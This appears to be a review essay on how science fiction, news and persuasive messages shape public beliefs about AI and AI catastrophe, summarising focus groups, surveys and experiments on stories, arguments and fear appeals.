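This position's own advocates distrust pictures, which is the most awkward objection to it. Carlsmith observes that when people head into something really new, any sufficiently concrete image of it is "predictably wrong". Anders went further and thought that people who put the hydrogen bomb into any familiar category, such as "weapon", had already misunderstood it, because they reduced it to one thing among others. A film that turns advanced AI into an army of metal soldiers does the same, since people already know how to think about enemy soldiers.

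A wrong picture can still be useful if only its details are wrong. Someone who left for the trenches in 1916 after reading an honest novel about the Crimean War would have pictured the wrong uniforms, weapons and diseases, but would have known more about war than someone who had seen only parades. For AI, the important things to get right might be that people come to depend on a system they cannot check, that the warning signs are ambiguous, and that those who could stop it have reasons to wait. A story can show these accurately even if the company is invented and the machine is impossible. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* does this fairly well, despite a computer the size of a mountain, because its makers lose control of a system that is doing roughly what they built it to do.

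The feeling a story produces, accurate or not, may also not carry over to the real danger. *Buffering effect of fiction on negative emotions* (2024) reports four experiments on how people respond to upsetting material when they take it for fiction rather than everyday life, and concludes that dark fiction makes negative emotions less intense. Stories might therefore be a bearable way to approach something people would otherwise avoid thinking about. The finding might equally mean that much of the dread depends on believing the events are real, a belief a novelist cannot offer.

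## The case that audiences know fiction from fact

Hardly anyone leaves a cinema believing that Skynet exists. Some media researchers think people use films much as they use proverbs, to make a point quickly or try out an idea, but form their opinions on other grounds. If they are right, few of people's beliefs about AI come from fiction, even though many of their images of it do.

### Monster carrots

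The best early evidence comes from arguments about biology. In the 2000s, leading British scientists and science organisations often blamed fiction for public unease about genetically modified (GM) crops, cloning and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). In *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) noted that scholars who wrote about this influence rarely spoke to audience members. One article that claimed to show how films and stories influence public attitudes to cloning included no research with the public.

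Hughes and Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups in England and Wales with 133 people, most of whom had no particular interest in the subject. Participants named more than 40 books and films they considered relevant, and someone brought up Frankenstein unprompted in about half the groups. The researchers also looked at how people used these stories, and found that mentioning Frankenstein did not always express a fear of science. Some used "Frankenstein" as shorthand for arrogant scientists who tamper with nature, while others used it to make fun of the fear. One participant, Olive, laughed at the word "Frankenfoods" because it reminded her of a scare in which "monster carrots are going to chase us down the streets".

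People relied more on fiction when they had little else to go on. Few knew much about nanotechnology, and a film or series was often the first source they could think of and sometimes the only one. They remembered the tiny robots that rebuild the spaceship in the comedy *Red Dwarf*, or the shrunken submarine that travels through a human body in *Fantastic Voyage*, neither of which is especially frightening. With more familiar technologies, people usually compared the stories with what they had learned from the news. Hughes and Kitzinger concluded that the harm a label like "Frankenstein" does to a technology depends less on the fiction than on how journalists first present the technology, including who is developing it and why.

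In *Frankenstein and the Debate Over Embryo Research*, Mulkay found that people in the British press and Parliament of the 1980s used negative images from science fiction when arguing about experiments on human embryos. But others could turn the same images to their own advantage.

Focus groups are useful for studying how people use a reference in conversation, but less useful for learning where their opinions come from. Someone who jokes about monster carrots in front of strangers may still hesitate in the supermarket, and few people like to admit a film has swayed them.

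Using fiction as shorthand can also have consequences. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) describe how New Yorkers reacted after the city's police acquired robotic dogs in 2020. Many residents thought of an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which very similar machines hunt people, and city council members mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the plan. The contract ended in April 2021. The episode may have created the objection, or it may have given people a quick way to express an existing objection to police surveillance.

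### "People who saw *Terminator* too many times"

Audiences who can tell fiction from fact may still mistake a real warning for fiction because it sounds like a film. In 2023 the cryptographer Matthew Green divided the people concerned with AI safety into those with worries about biased content that could potentially be addressed and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, replies that people fall back on fiction because history offers so few examples of a new technology threatening to end the world. When the rapper Snoop Dogg heard that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, considered it unsafe, he asked whether we were in a movie. Hinton had left Google to give such warnings more freely.

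A fairer version of Green's jibe is that if many people believe in a danger only because they saw a film, their number adds nothing to the evidence for it. This is a reason to discount the number of believers, but not an argument that someone can check without having seen the film.

After interviewing scientists and policymakers, Jenny Kitzinger saw science fiction as an alibi in 2010, according to Pintér (2026) in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI. When the public worries about a technology, its developers can blame the films and avoid discussing the worry. Kitzinger also found a double standard, in which frightening stories are treated as an unacceptable influence on the public but hopeful ones as a welcome inspiration to experts.

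The argument over autonomous weapons, which choose their targets without human input, fits her account. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of developing them accuse the campaigners of scaremongering with pop culture. AI experts have also been quick to call things fiction. Almost all the academics Chubb and colleagues interviewed in 2020 said superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality. They may have had good technical reasons at the time, but people can repeat the word "fiction" more easily than the reasons, and can keep using it after the reasons no longer hold.

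All this shows that experts and commentators sometimes dismiss warnings as science fiction. It says little about how often the public does.

### Sixty students in Budapest

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) report the most detailed recent study of how ordinary people use science fiction to think about AI. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, 30 of them before the release of ChatGPT (October 2021 to April 2022) and 30 after it (October 2024 to February 2025). They excluded STEM students and anyone with a job in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

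Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. About a third used a title in place of a description, like the student who answered a question about a very bad future with "Like the Matrix!" Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them also mentioned it unprompted. Most students could name only one or two titles, and some had picked up the plots without watching the films. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Another knew about machine takeovers from other people and from jokes on the internet.

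These seven students may have been right about themselves, if Kitzinger is right that people can mention a film without having taken any beliefs from it. But their answers suggest that people are poor judges of how much they use films to think.

Most of the students treated the films as exaggerations with some truth in them. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. One student first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection decided that things would not turn out like that. Several pointed out that films need conflict to attract viewers. A few had come to view AI more favorably because the films seemed so unfairly negative about it, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

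### What the students could imagine and what they expected

Vicsek and Pinter distinguish imagination, which covers any future a person can describe, from expectation, which covers only what the person thinks will happen. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely. In another part of the interview, they asked what the students expected to happen.

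The students' bad futures included a world in flames, a civil war between people and robots, a dictatorship of machines, and people with nothing left to do, as in *WALL-E*. Most of the good futures were short or vague. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country would be safer. Others described robots that cook and wash the dishes, or a house that obeys spoken commands. Very few students mentioned a film when describing these futures, and their examples included *Elysium*, in which the rich live in comfort on a space station while everyone else stays on a ruined Earth. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories.

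The students thought the dark futures were unlikely, at least in the extreme form shown in films, but considered robots that make daily life easier achievable. This is surprising because, according to the availability heuristic, the futures that came to mind most easily should have seemed the most probable.

The students may have resisted the heuristic because they knew where their mental pictures came from. People seem to give less weight to how easy or hard a mental task feels when they can explain the feeling, as Winkielman and colleagues found with childhood memories. A student who knows that Hollywood makes many films about robot wars can explain why a robot war is easy to picture. The interviews could not test this explanation, but if it is right, it strongly supports the view that audiences can guard against fiction's influence themselves.

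Most students did not rule out the dark futures, but many thought something like them might happen only in 100 to 200 years, which would mean that nobody has to act now. If Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is even roughly right about the danger within the next decade, these students made a serious mistake even though they could tell fiction from fact. They had good reason to dismiss the robot armies, but they may also have dismissed the possibility that the danger is near, without a separate reason.

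Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because the concerns resemble film plots. Their interviews give more support to a milder claim, that people think the concerns have some merit but apply to a later century.

People may also find disaster easier to describe than happiness whatever they watch, which could explain the imagination gap without a shortage of hopeful stories. To show that films are responsible, researchers would need to find a smaller gap for a technology that rarely features in disaster films, or in a country with different stories, such as Japan.

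The sample was too small and unrepresentative to infer that five-sixths of Hungarians, or even of Hungarian students, would mention science fiction. All the participants were young, educated and living in a capital city. Their culture may matter less than it seems, since Hungarians mostly watch American science fiction and no student mentioned a Hungarian work. The questions probably matter more, because someone asked to describe a terrible future with robots is likely to think of a film. The figure of 50 out of 60 may therefore overstate how often people mention science fiction in ordinary conversation.

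### Do heavy viewers think differently?

Researchers have also used surveys to compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. Many start from cultivation theory, developed by the American communication scholar George Gerbner, which holds that heavy viewers gradually come to see the world as television portrays it. Gerbner studied television as a whole, but others have applied the theory to single genres. If the AI on screen is mostly murderous, the theory predicts that science fiction fans will fear AI more than other people do.

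In a 2015 survey described by Pintér, Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee used seven-point scales to measure how often 1,541 American adults watched science fiction. People who watched more were also more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The relationship was moderately strong and remained after Liang and Lee allowed for demographic differences.

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found no such overall pattern. The researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Participants reported how often they watched science fiction, on a four-point scale from "less than a few times a month" to "nearly every day". They also rated their support for developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI. The researchers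 reversed the answers on a ban and averaged the three ratings into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly supportive).

In March, each step up in viewing was associated with 0.04 points more support, after the researchers adjusted for news habits, politics, education and other background differences. Each step also predicted a further gain of 0.02 points by the autumn. Neither figure was statistically significant. The second had a standard error of 0.03, so the results are compatible with the most frequent viewers ending up anywhere from about 0.1 points lower to about 0.2 points higher than the least frequent. A large overall effect during those six months is therefore unlikely.

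The same survey helps distinguish the images people associate with AI from their beliefs about it. When participants wrote down the first thing that AI brought to mind, 11% named something from science fiction. Only 35 people mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet, while 554 mentioned robots in general. Frequent viewers were more likely to name a film or series, and the odds rose by about a third with each step up in viewing frequency. But they were no more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control. People who did describe it that way supported AI 0.26 points less, while people who named a work of science fiction supported it about as much as everyone else. These results are consistent with Kitzinger's argument.

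Viewing did matter in combination with other habits. The table shows the support that the researchers' model predicts for the autumn.

| Other habit | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

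Brewer and colleagues had predicted that fans who followed the news would be especially favourable. American news stories about AI in that period presented it as progress more often than as a runaway danger (55% against 33%), so the news may have encouraged fans to take the friendly machines seriously and the menacing ones lightly. The researchers had made no prediction about conversation, but suggest that people prefer to talk about the menacing machines. Both effects are small. Adding the combinations of habits to the model raised the share of variation in support that it explained from 48.5% to 49.3%. If the explanation about news is right, the pattern may have reversed by now, because the heads of AI companies have themselves brought the risk of extinction into the news.

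The survey could miss the influence of fiction that people encountered years earlier. Someone who saw *The Terminator* at fourteen had probably been influenced by it long before March 2020, so a change in their views over the following six months would not reveal that influence. People can also support AI research while fearing a catastrophe, so their support doesn't show that they are unworried.

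Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in the same spring and asked more directly about a takeover. Of these, 560 said they learned about AI from entertainment, almost as many as the 572 who named the news. Yet those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. Only 228 people overall believed this, compared with 624 who thought AI could replace human jobs.

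People's answers did differ depending on whether they thought entertainment portrays AI realistically. The last column of the next table gives the odds ratio, which is the odds of holding a belief among people who found the portrayals realistic, divided by the odds among people who did not. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Belief | Finds AI on screen realistic | Finds it unrealistic | Odds ratio |
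|---|---|---|---|
| Could feel affection for an AI* | 42% | 15% | 4.0 |
| Optimistic about the future of AI* | 83% | 64% | 2.8 |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% | 1.3 |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 0.6 |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 0.5 |

*Leaving out people who gave a neutral answer.

Nader and colleagues take this as a sign that entertainment can affect beliefs. The takeover result is weak support, because a gap of five percentage points between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily arise by chance. They report a p-value of 0.005, but that presumably also reflects the answers of people who were neutral about realism. The beliefs could also come first, since someone who already thinks AI could take over will find *The Terminator* more realistic.

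Respondents found some stories more realistic than others. Of those surveyed, 57% found *Black Mirror* realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films and 29% for *The Matrix*. In a focus group before the survey, one participant thought an AI doomsday was realistic but would look nothing like the films. This person feared a system "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another" that destroys the world by accident while trying to improve some product.

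Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether reminding people of science fiction films changes their answers about autonomous weapons. In 2013 they surveyed 1,000 Americans about these weapons and about which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, several of which featured killer robots. Half the participants answered the film questions first, so the films were fresh in their minds when they answered the weapons questions. Overall, this reminder made no significant difference, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". Young and Carpenter published the study in 2018 and describe it on the politics site Good Authority.

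People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased opposition among the most devoted viewers. Pintér adds that viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. The reminder's effect on devoted viewers is the best evidence in these surveys that a film can influence a judgment about a real technology. But that group was small, and researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some differences by chance.

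For everyone else, the result counts against Yudkowsky's view that a film can influence people's judgment simply by coming to mind. The result may not extend to superintelligence, though, because people already know a good deal about war and weapons. Many participants gave moral or tactical reasons for opposing the weapons, and few cited science fiction. Carpenter concluded elsewhere that people fear killer robots because such machines are frightening, whatever campaigners call them.

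These surveys conflict less than they first seem to. Fans were more fearful than other people when researchers asked about robots and weapons, which the films show, but no different when researchers asked about support for AI in general. Fans may also see both more risk and more benefit in technology. Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues, in *Fictional scenarios, real concerns*, found in a representative American survey that people who paid more attention to science fiction saw more of both in editing human genes.

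### Why fans often like the technology

People who often watch films in which machines kill their makers are sometimes more enthusiastic about the technology. The simplest explanation is that people who already like technology choose films about it. Some other trait could also lead to both. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, for example, younger people and men were more optimistic about AI, and they may also watch more science fiction. Researchers can adjust for age and sex, but not for traits they did not measure, such as curiosity. Surveying the same people twice shows whether viewing came before a change of opinion, but an unmeasured trait could still have caused that change.

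Watching films and shows about AI could also make people view it more favourably. Many machines on screen are friendly, and when Nader and colleagues asked which images of AI came to mind, more people chose helpful robots (647) than killer robots (527). *Optimus Primed*, a 2020 study of how people picture robots, cites a finding by Sundar and colleagues that people who remembered more film robots, particularly humanlike ones they sympathised with, were less anxious about robots.

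Films can also make a strange technology easier to understand. In an experiment by Appel and co-authors, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots than people who watched a different film. This clearer understanding was associated with more openness towards the robots.

Researchers sometimes credit fiction with differences in attitudes that could have other causes. Pintér reports that Laura Sartori and Giulia Bocca found more fear of AI among Italians born between 1997 and 2003 than among older people, and partly attributed the difference to works such as *Black Mirror*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina*. But young Americans had access to the same works, and they were more optimistic than older Americans in the survey by Nader and colleagues.

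### Have news and chatbots replaced the films?

The focus groups on nanotechnology suggest that people lean on fiction when they have little else to go on. If so, fiction should matter less as AI fills the news and people use it every day. There were signs of this before ChatGPT. When Brewer and colleagues asked people in 2020 what AI brought to mind, those who followed technology news were less likely to name science fiction. Pintér describes a 2013 study by Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues in which people who met a real robot adjusted their earlier hopes and fears to fit what they saw.

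The Budapest interviews also support this view. In 2021–22, many students had never used an advanced AI system, and several said their only experience was with assistants like Siri, which they did not consider real AI. Many of the students interviewed three years later had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The earlier students often assumed that AI would not be truly creative for the foreseeable future, but few of the later students did.

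The size of this shift is uncertain, because Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students each time and do not say how many mentioned films in each period. Some students felt that using AI had shown them the films were exaggerated, while others thought it partly confirmed the films and wondered what would come next if ChatGPT could already talk so fluently.

Using a chatbot every day gives people a good picture of a chatbot, but not of an AI system escaping human control. In 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, one Budapest student still imagined the worst future as "something like in movies", with everything in flames and people fighting robots. The news of 2026 has made such a future sound more plausible to many people, but mostly through warnings and percentages, which are hard to picture. Films are therefore probably still the main source of people's images of AI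 catastrophe, though probably no longer of AI in general. Researchers could check this by repeating the open question from 2020, once about AI and once about AI ending the human race. The share of people who name science fiction has probably fallen below 11% for the first question, but is very likely much higher for the second.

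## Experiments on stories, arguments and concern about AI

People choose what they watch, so surveys of film fans cannot show whether a story makes people worry about AI. In an experiment, the researcher decides who reads what. If people need stories to feel an unfamiliar danger, a story should raise their concern more than an argument or a statistic about the same danger. If audiences keep fiction apart from fact, an invented story should have little effect on their concern. Researchers have run several relevant experiments since late 2022, mostly with short texts and paid online participants.

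### One victim or many

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues compared stories with statistics. They prepared two short texts on each of four topics: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One text was about a single victim, and the other described the scale of the problem in numbers. ChatGPT was used for the first drafts. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one text and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

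Concern rose whichever text people read, but it rose more after a story about one victim. Ward and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.06, which was statistically significant (p = 0.016) but too small to notice in a single person on any ordinary rating scale.

Participants also found the single-victim stories more vivid. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate factor and the remainder. Vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 difference, and a feeling of control over the risk accounted for almost none. They concluded that vividness fully explained the difference, but their estimate of the remainder was too imprecise to show that it was zero. They also did not control how vivid each reader found a text, so readers who were more alarmed for some other reason may have rated it as more vivid.

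Ward and colleagues connect their result with the identifiable victim effect. A described victim differs from a statistic partly because readers learn something about the person, so Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested identification without any description. People were more generous when the victim had already been selected, even though they knew nothing about that person.

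Later research has weakened the evidence for the effect. Lee and Feeley's *The identifiable victim effect* (2016) reported a very small average across 41 studies, a correlation of 0.05, or about 0.1 SD. The effect was reliable mainly in narrow conditions, such as a request for money with a photograph of a poor child who bore little blame for the situation. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed these studies in 2023, corrected for publication bias, and got a correlation of 0.002. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records that Maier's team also failed to reproduce a well-known 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis with 13,259 participants, does support a related idea called compassion fade, the tendency to help less as the number of victims grows.

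Ward and colleagues' explanation could be correct even if the identifiable victim effect does not hold up. If vividness is what raises concern, a writer could achieve it by describing a hospital ward or a control room as well as by describing one victim.

The most compelling text in their study, about one victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, was also the only invented one. The others came from news reports. This counts against the view that people discount what they know to be made up. But a nerve agent is deadlier than a biased camera or a rude chatbot, so the subject may have mattered more than the way it was told.

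Most of the texts were about harms that already happen to particular people. An AI catastrophe has no victims yet, and its victims could include everyone. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and still advise people who warn about extinction to be vivid. That may be good advice, but it goes beyond their data. The story with the deadliest harm was about people misusing AI to make a weapon, which is quite different from a system escaping human control.

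### Arguments without a story

To know whether a story adds anything, we need to know what a plain argument does. AI Impacts, a group best known for surveying AI researchers, ran four informal polls of about 570 Americans, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

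In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose about 1.3 percentage points, from about 24%. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The pollsters introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, and two of the real arguments did worse than the dummy at raising estimates.

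In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk and 7 raised it. One person rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. In the main poll, the argument from expert opinion raised estimates least. A reader of the results suggested this was because it mentioned experts who put the risk at around 5%, lower than many participants' existing estimates.

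When a study asks people the same question twice, some will change their answer because they have forgotten the first one or assume the researcher expects a change. Without a group that reads something irrelevant, such as the dummy argument, researchers can't tell how much of a shift came from the text.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, reported larger shifts in an early study by Alexia Georgiadis. In December 2022, 500 Americans and Dutch people read a news article or watched a video about the danger. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. In the Observatory's follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023, concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the item. Every participant in both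 studies received a warning, so there was no control group.

These results may also be out of date. Before seeing anything, only about 7% of the first study's participants listed AI among three possible causes of human extinction. By the follow-up in April 2023, the figure was about 12%. Warnings about extinction have often been in the news since then, so fewer people would now be hearing them for the first time.

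A speaker at a live event has much longer to make an argument than a survey paragraph allows. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned the audience of a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions.

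Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. People who knew less about the subject moved further:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
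|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One would expect this pattern if the arguments themselves changed people's minds, because the arguments were new to some listeners and familiar to others. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk, and people shaken by the talk may have decided that they had known little beforehand. The row for experts includes only two people.

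This study also had no control group. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll, and those who disliked the talk may have skipped the second survey. Soares gave the talk, wrote the book under discussion and co-wrote the study. The audience was also unusual, with an average initial estimate of 50.5%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%.

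Specialists seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with AI research or industry experience and gave each person one of four readings. The most vivid was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of how AI might develop over the next few years. The others were a sober summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly overall, but the differences between readings were not statistically significant.

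Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. Some readers trust a text less when it resembles a story; one participant, for example, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or roughly 22 for each reading, so Field could have detected only a large difference. The result is weak evidence that vividness doesn't help persuade experts, and even weaker evidence about everyone else.

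In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues mainly studied whether reading descriptions that make AI sound human changes people's views of it. To check that a single reading could change opinions at all, they gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risk and other large-scale harms. They analysed the answers of 97 people who read it and passed a comprehension test.

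These readers came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Using Bayes factors, Hou and colleagues found that the data fitted a change in views of AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change, and a change in views of safety testing about 37 times better. The result was inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to catastrophic AI risk. The researchers had asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which may have hidden a real change.

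The other 718 participants read neutral articles, some written in human terms (how models "think") and some in mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to their views. This suggests that a few human-sounding verbs in the news do not lead readers to imagine a hostile AI, although films make machines seem human in many more ways.

### Writing oneself into the story

Ashkinaze and colleagues let participants write about themselves, whereas people in all the studies above read or heard what somebody else had written. In two experiments published in October 2026, each person answered some questions about their life, and a system called the As-If Machine then produced the opening of a story in which a future event affected that person. The participant continued the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, the system suggested a few more words. Participants accepted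 about 4,000 of more than 23,000 suggestions.

The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, concerned science funding. One group wrote about needing a specialist and having to wait 14 months because the government had cut the grants that train such doctors. A second group read an existing story about doctors curing a girl's cancer with a new therapy. A third used the same writing system as the first group to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same design but concerned a cyberattack on satellites, and its existing story came from a NATO workshop.

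Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close the issue felt to people, for example whether they could imagine its effects on their own lives, and what they thought about policy. The table gives the differences in standard deviations. The last row is the second row minus the first, so it is approximate.

| Comparison | Science: closeness | Science: attitudes | Satellites: closeness | Satellites: attitudes |
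|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own story against expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Own story against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10* | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Expert-written story against unrelated writing | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

*Not statistically significant.

The last row is the most relevant to films and novels because they are also about other people. The expert-written stories made the issues feel about half a standard deviation closer than unrelated writing did, but they barely changed what people wanted the government to do.

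Co-writing changed attitudes much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had settled views on science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. In the first experiment, participants who knew little about the subject changed their attitudes, while better-informed ones hardly did. If this explanation is right, a story about AI would have changed attitudes more in 2022 than it would now, since AI is constantly in the news and American liberals and conservatives have begun to divide over it.

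The researchers also tried to work out why co-writing beat the ready-made stories. They pooled the two experiments and estimated how much of the difference in attitudes was explained by how close the issue felt to people, and how much by narrative transportation, or absorption in the story. Closeness alone accounted for about 0.15 SD, and closeness acting through greater absorption accounted for a further 0.05 SD. Absorption by itself accounted for none of the difference, because people who wrote their own story were no more absorbed than their feeling of closeness would predict.

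Absorption may still matter. People in both groups had a story to be absorbed in, and the more absorbed ones held more supportive attitudes. The result suggests only that a personal story has a further advantage, which seems to be that people see what the event would mean for them. About a third of the favourable comments in the satellite experiment described discovering a hidden dependence, often on card and phone payments. These analyses are correlational, since the researchers measured closeness, absorption and attitudes at the same time.

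An event does not feel personal just because it is near. UC Merced describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a co-author told Americans that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the latest. Campaigners who focus on arguing that catastrophe is only a few years away may therefore raise less concern than they expect.

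Participants' complaints about the As-If Machine would be useful to novelists. The 14-month wait was among the details people most often praised and most often objected to. It helped some picture the problem but gave others a specific claim to reject. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, or, as one person put it, "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so involved in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. Two people found that the system had invented details about their lives, including a phone call to a dead aunt.

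Neither topic was AI risk, and the results don't transfer easily to it. A person can imagine standing at a till with no cash after satellites fail and working out what to do, but there is little to work out in a story where AI kills everyone. The method would probably better suit the period before a catastrophe, when someone's bank, employer and doctor come to rely on systems that nobody can check. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could also use such a system to make a manufactured risk feel relevant to a chosen audience. They asked their questions immediately after the task, so nobody knows whether the feeling lasted.

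### Whether fear moves people or turns them away

Anders wanted people to frighten their neighbours, but a frightened person may stop listening. In an influential 1992 model, the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed that frightened people act if they believe some action would help, and otherwise protect themselves by denying the danger. Warnings about AI seem likely to lead to denial, because most people can do very little about AI.

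Johanna tested this on 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. One group read a frightening article about how AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. A second read a hopeful article that described the same kinds of danger but focused on efforts to prevent them, and a third read an article that moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of the articles.

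The frightening article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of the frightening article's readers rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it as extremely low. So fear did not make readers dismiss the danger, although they found the frightening article less credible, which reduced its effect.

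The results differed when Johanna asked what should be done. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between articles were not statistically significant. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work, which fits Witte's model. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was highest after the frightening article. Readers of both the frightening and the hopeful article were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or talk to someone about the risks.

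Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article of each kind, so a difference other than tone, such as a better example, could explain the results. The articles presented a danger and a remedy side by side, whereas the remedy in a disaster film is usually a hero, which gives viewers little reason to think that regulation would help.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should stop leading with extinction altogether. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI safety, so this is advice from people who take the danger seriously. They give three reasons why talk of extinction fails:

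- People avoid reminders of their own death and defend themselves against them.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so a story of rapid progress feels unrealistic.
- They engage poorly with events that have no connection to their own experience.

They grant that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have given the public some way to picture losing control of AI, but fear that such films leave people putting an AI takeover in the same category as superhero villains.

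To test their advice, they showed 18 one-sentence messages, three on each of six themes, to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each participant repeatedly saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method shows which messages people prefer but not whether any of them works. One theme would have come last whether all 18 messages had made people more concerned or none had any effect. Trippenbach and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone later signed a petition or wrote to a politician. The ranking is useful for a campaign that can afford only one advertisement, but it does not show that people reject warnings about extinction. Johanna's control group provides some evidence that they do not.

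The evidence for the psychology behind the advice is also mixed. The idea that reminders of death make people defensive comes from terror management theory, but other researchers failed to reproduce one of the theory's standard effects in two experiments, one of them with 784 Americans. The point about personal experience has better support because it agrees with what Ashkinaze and colleagues found. Trippenbach and colleagues also observe that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of expert warnings and rose in August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Those were true stories about individual victims, and parents could imagine being in the families' place.

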